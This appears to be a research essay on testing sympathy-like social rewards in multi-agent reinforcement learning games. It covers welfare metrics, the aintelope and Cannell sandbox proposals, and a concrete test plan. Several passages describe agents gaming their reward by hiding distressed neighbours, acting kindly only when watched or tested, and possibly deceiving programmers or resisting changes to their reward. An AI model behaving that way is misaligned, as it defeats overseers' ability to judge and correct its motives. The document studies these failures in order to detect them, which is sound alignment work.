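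In a master's thesis from Utrecht, *Social curiosity in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Heemskerk (2020) found no conclusive effect of adding rewards for curiosity or empowerment in either game. But Heemskerk didn't test inequity aversion or SVO, and didn't tune the learning algorithm.

### Choosing what to measure

Whoever runs a test also has to decide what counts as a good result. Suppose three groups of five agents finish a game of Cleanup with these returns:

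| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual returns | 100, 100, 100, 100, 1 | 60 each | 10 each |
| Collective return | 401 | 300 | 50 |
| Lowest return | 1 | 60 | 10 |
| Equality | 0.80 | 1 | 1 |
| Nash welfare | 40 | 60 | 10 |

Equality here is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. Nash welfare multiplies the five returns and takes the fifth root:

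(R₁ · R₂ · R₃ · R₄ · R₅)^(1/5)

Collective return is higher in A than in B, but Nash welfare is higher in B because one agent in A gets almost nothing. Equality is the same in B and C, although everyone in B has six times as much as in C.

Nash welfare has weaknesses of its own. If the poorest agent in A got 10 instead of 1, the group's Nash welfare would rise to 63 and overtake B's, even though that agent would still get only a sixth of what everyone in B gets. Someone who cares most about the worst-off should therefore also report the lowest return. Nash welfare also becomes misleading when fines push returns below zero. Two agents with −10 each would have the same Nash welfare as two agents with 10 each, because both products are 100.

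Harvest also needs a measure of sustainability, commonly the average step at which agents collect their apples. If agents strip the orchard at a steady rate in the first 100 of 1,000 steps, the average is about 50. If they harvest steadily to the end, it is about 500. Agents can also be too restrained. In Guo and colleagues' open version of Harvest, altruistic SVO agents left about 38 apples on the map and earned 255, while agents that shared one common reward left 24 and earned 420. Guo and colleagues explain that altruistic agents may leave apples for others that don't take them either.

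The contest adds another requirement to report strangers' returns separately. None of these numbers shows a motive, but we still need them to test motives, because we do that by changing the situation and seeing whose returns fall.

### Two plans to develop kindness in simulation

In 2022, three members of the effective altruism community in Hamburg responded to Byrnes's call for research on human social instincts by starting aintelope, a project that proposed using simulations to develop social instincts for AGI. According to their announcement, *Brain-like AGI project "aintelope"*, they had built a toy world with simple learning agents and collected more than 60 candidate instincts from neuroscience and other sources.

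The plan was to start with food-related drives in a single agent and test whether a few instincts could shape complex behaviour and shorten training. Groups of agents would come later, with social cues intended to produce cooperation. An update followed in February 2024. The original announcement contains plans but no results on kindness, so it is evidence that people took up Byrnes's idea, but not that the idea works.

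The team ideally wanted agents to behave in a way "consistent with having values like altruism or honesty". That target is too easy on its own because it concerns only behaviour, not motives. But starting with one agent is sensible, because if an agent can't learn to feed itself, we can learn little about its social drives from its failure to feed others.

Jacob Cannell made a much more ambitious proposal the same year, in *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*. Cannell expects AGI to resemble the brain and wants to develop its altruism by trial and error inside sealed simulations. Small societies of AGIs would grow up there without knowing their world was simulated, and perhaps without the concepts to suspect it.

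The designers would create situations in which an agent's choice matters a great deal to others. Human judges would score the choice, and could inspect the agent's thoughts as well as its behaviour. The agents would never receive the scores, so they couldn't learn to please the judges.

For the most promising designs, Cannell suggests a final test in which one agent gains something like magical powers. It can either die to bring back all the other agents and empower them permanently, or keep power over the world forever, to the others' detriment. Alternatively, the other agents could be taken out of several simulations and allowed to choose which winner's world they would rather live in.

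Cannell's final choice would test whether decent motives survive when nobody can punish or shame an agent, which Cleanup can't test. Byrnes's pessimist and optimist disagree about this. Cannell expects young agents to need selfish drives to learn, and compares them to selfish children who grow into altruistic adults. Designers would therefore have to test each agent repeatedly as it developed, and a bad early score wouldn't necessarily rule it out.

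Byrnes's own account of motivation suggests a serious difficulty, because it holds that desires keep changing as the brain learns what brings reward. An AGI that left the simulation would discover computers, real people and the fact that its whole life had been a test. Each discovery could give it new ways to get social reward that it hadn't known about when the judges scored its motives. Keeping the AGI ignorant would avoid this problem but prevent it from doing most of the work people might want from it.

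If designers test thousands of agent designs and keep those that make the right final choice, some may pass for reasons unrelated to care, such as a quirk that makes them dislike magic. Inspecting the agents' thoughts would help only if the judges could interpret them correctly.

### A test plan for a sympathy reward

A smaller experiment could start now, with ordinary learning agents. The following plan is an illustration, not an established protocol. Suppose a programmer wants to test a simple version of Sympathy Reward in five-player Cleanup:

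uᵢ = rᵢ + w · (1/(N−1)) · Σⱼ≠ᵢ ŝᵢⱼ

Here ŝᵢⱼ is agent i's estimate of how agent j feels, from −1 for distress to +1 for pleasure. Little in standard Cleanup would distress an agent except fines, so the programmer adds hunger. An agent that hasn't eaten for 50 steps starts to lose reward and turns from blue to grey, which is a crude substitute for a pained expression.

The programmer runs every test on selfish agents and guilty agents as well as the candidate. The selfish agents show how much helping happens without a social reward, and the guilty agents show whether a test can detect an agent that only wants relief. The programmer also runs each test with learning switched off, to see what the agent has already learned to do, and with learning left on, to see what behavior the reward eventually produces. The second result matters more for a brain-like AGI that never stops learning.

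To remove direct access to rewards, the programmer first trains the candidate with the simulator's exact values for ŝ, then trains it again with estimates. Self-reference, in which agents judge others' rewards by their own, would be an intermediate step. In the harder version, the candidate gets only its own view of the map, so it has to learn what a grey neighbour means.

Suppose selfish groups earn 250 and candidates with exact values earn 1,250, a gain of 1,000. The programmer might decide in advance that the candidate must keep at least half of that gain without privileged access. A total of 400 would then count against it, since it would have kept only 15%. Bringing apples to a grey scarecrow while ignoring a hungry neighbour whose colour was hidden would also count against it, because it would have learned to respond to the colour grey rather than to hunger.

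One test is to change the game so that cleaning the river does nothing and apples grow only if someone waters the trees. An agent that wanted its neighbours to eat should eventually stop cleaning and start watering. If the agent kept cleaning long after the apples had stopped growing, or gave up on helping altogether, that would count against the proposed instinct.

The agent might fail to discover watering, however, so the programmer also needs a version in which watering feeds only the agent. If it learns to water for its own benefit but not for its neighbours', inability is a less likely explanation for its failure to help them.

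Testing a social instinct on one new rule wouldn't be enough, because the designer could tune the reward to that rule. *OpenSocialJax* shows how to produce many more. In its version of Cleanup, agents have to find out which ordered pairs of tools remove which kinds of waste, and there are more than 57 million possible sets of rules. Language models made nearly all their discoveries about the tools in their first two attempts at a map, but these discoveries didn't reliably keep them cooperating, and fewer and fewer agents did the cleaning. Those models had no social reward, so the same games could be used to test whether adding one makes a difference.

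A proposed social instinct should be tested among players whose needs differ. Melting Pot already has a suitable game, Allelopathic Harvest, in which 16 players replant berry bushes in three colours. Each player gets a reward of 2 for a berry of its favourite colour and 1 for any other. The more bushes share a colour, the faster berries of that colour ripen, so a field of one colour ripens three times as fast as an even mixture.

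This test would change the original game, in which no berry harms anyone, by making red berries the candidate's favourite but having them make half its neighbours ill. The candidate would have a private food supply, so whatever it planted would feed only the others. It would count against the candidate if it kept planting red bushes for neighbours it had often seen turn grey after eating from them. The test would detect an agent that projects its own tastes onto others. The usual asymmetric dilemmas may miss such an agent because their players differ only in how much they gain from the same apple.

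**One test removes the threat of fines.** The candidate trains among bots that can fine it, and then the programmer disables the bots' beams but not the candidate's own. Bots are better partners than learning agents because learning agents would also change their behaviour once the fines stopped.

If the candidate's cleaning gradually fell to the level of the selfish agents, that would count against it. If it began using its beam to drive the others away from the apples, that would count against it even more. A small drop in cleaning would be harder to interpret, since the candidate could have been acting from both fear and sympathy.

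The programmer gives the candidate an easy way to avoid seeing distress by adding a screen that hides the other players, then compares how often the candidate helps with and without the screen. This follows the logic of Batson's experiments, in which some students could leave instead of watching someone suffer.

Suppose that seeing a hungry neighbour lowers the candidate's reward by 1 per step for 20 steps. Feeding the neighbour takes five steps, during which the candidate could have eaten five apples. Putting up the screen takes one step and no apples:

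| Choice | Lost to distress | Apples missed | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Feed the neighbour | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Put up the screen | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If the candidate helped when there was no screen but hid the neighbour when there was one, that would count against it. The programmer should also check how often it uses the screen when its neighbours are content, in case it presses the button regardless of how they feel.

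The table suggests that this candidate will fail once it has learned its reward well, because its formula responds only to what the candidate can see. The programmer could try to fix this by having the formula use the last estimate of each neighbour's feelings until the candidate looks again. Hiding a hungry neighbour would then bring no relief. But the candidate might learn to avoid places where it could find a hungry neighbour, so the fixed version would need a test for that too.

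**The tests should include partners that exploit kindness.** Melting Pot has scenarios in which free riders visit a group trying to keep the river clean. The rules written by the contest's winning team are also public, and could be used to create more cunning opponents. The programmer could also add a bot that turns grey whenever the candidate is near, however much the bot has eaten.

The candidate's sympathy would be too easy to exploit if it kept giving the faker more help than a neighbour that was really hungry. The candidate could also become too suspicious and refuse to help anyone after meeting one faker. The lowest return would help reveal either failure, as long as the programmer included the candidate's own return. How much a kind agent should still give to a known cheat is a moral question that the programmer has to settle before running the test.

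If the candidate fails, the programmer will adjust the formula and try again. After enough rounds, the candidate may pass because the programmer has fitted the formula to these six tests. The programmer should therefore hold back some games and partners until the end, and these should differ more from the practice versions than the contest's final scenarios did.

### When a much stronger agent takes the tests

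A candidate that passes every test, including the games that the programmer held back, will have kept helping in several situations where a selfish or guilty agent would have stopped. That is better evidence than a high score in ordinary Cleanup, but it comes from an agent with few options. The screen is an escape that the programmer thought of and built. A far more capable agent could invent its own, such as painting its hungry neighbours blue.

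Switching off four bots' beams is also a very mild form of power, so the test doesn't show what an agent would do if it could deceive its programmers or stop them from changing its reward. A capable agent might also work out that it was in a test and help for that reason. Even real concern for grey squares might not carry over to people, whose distress is harder to recognise and who often disagree about what would help.

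The programmer could learn more by repeating the tests on a series of agents with the same social reward but increasing ability to plan. If agents that plan two steps ahead feed a hungry neighbour 90% of the time when the screen is available, and those that plan eight steps ahead do so 60% of the time, the trend is a warning even if both results count as passes. Cannell similarly wants many evaluations to find out how altruism changes as agents become more capable. But people would still be able to switch off every agent in the series, and an agent might behave differently once they couldn't.
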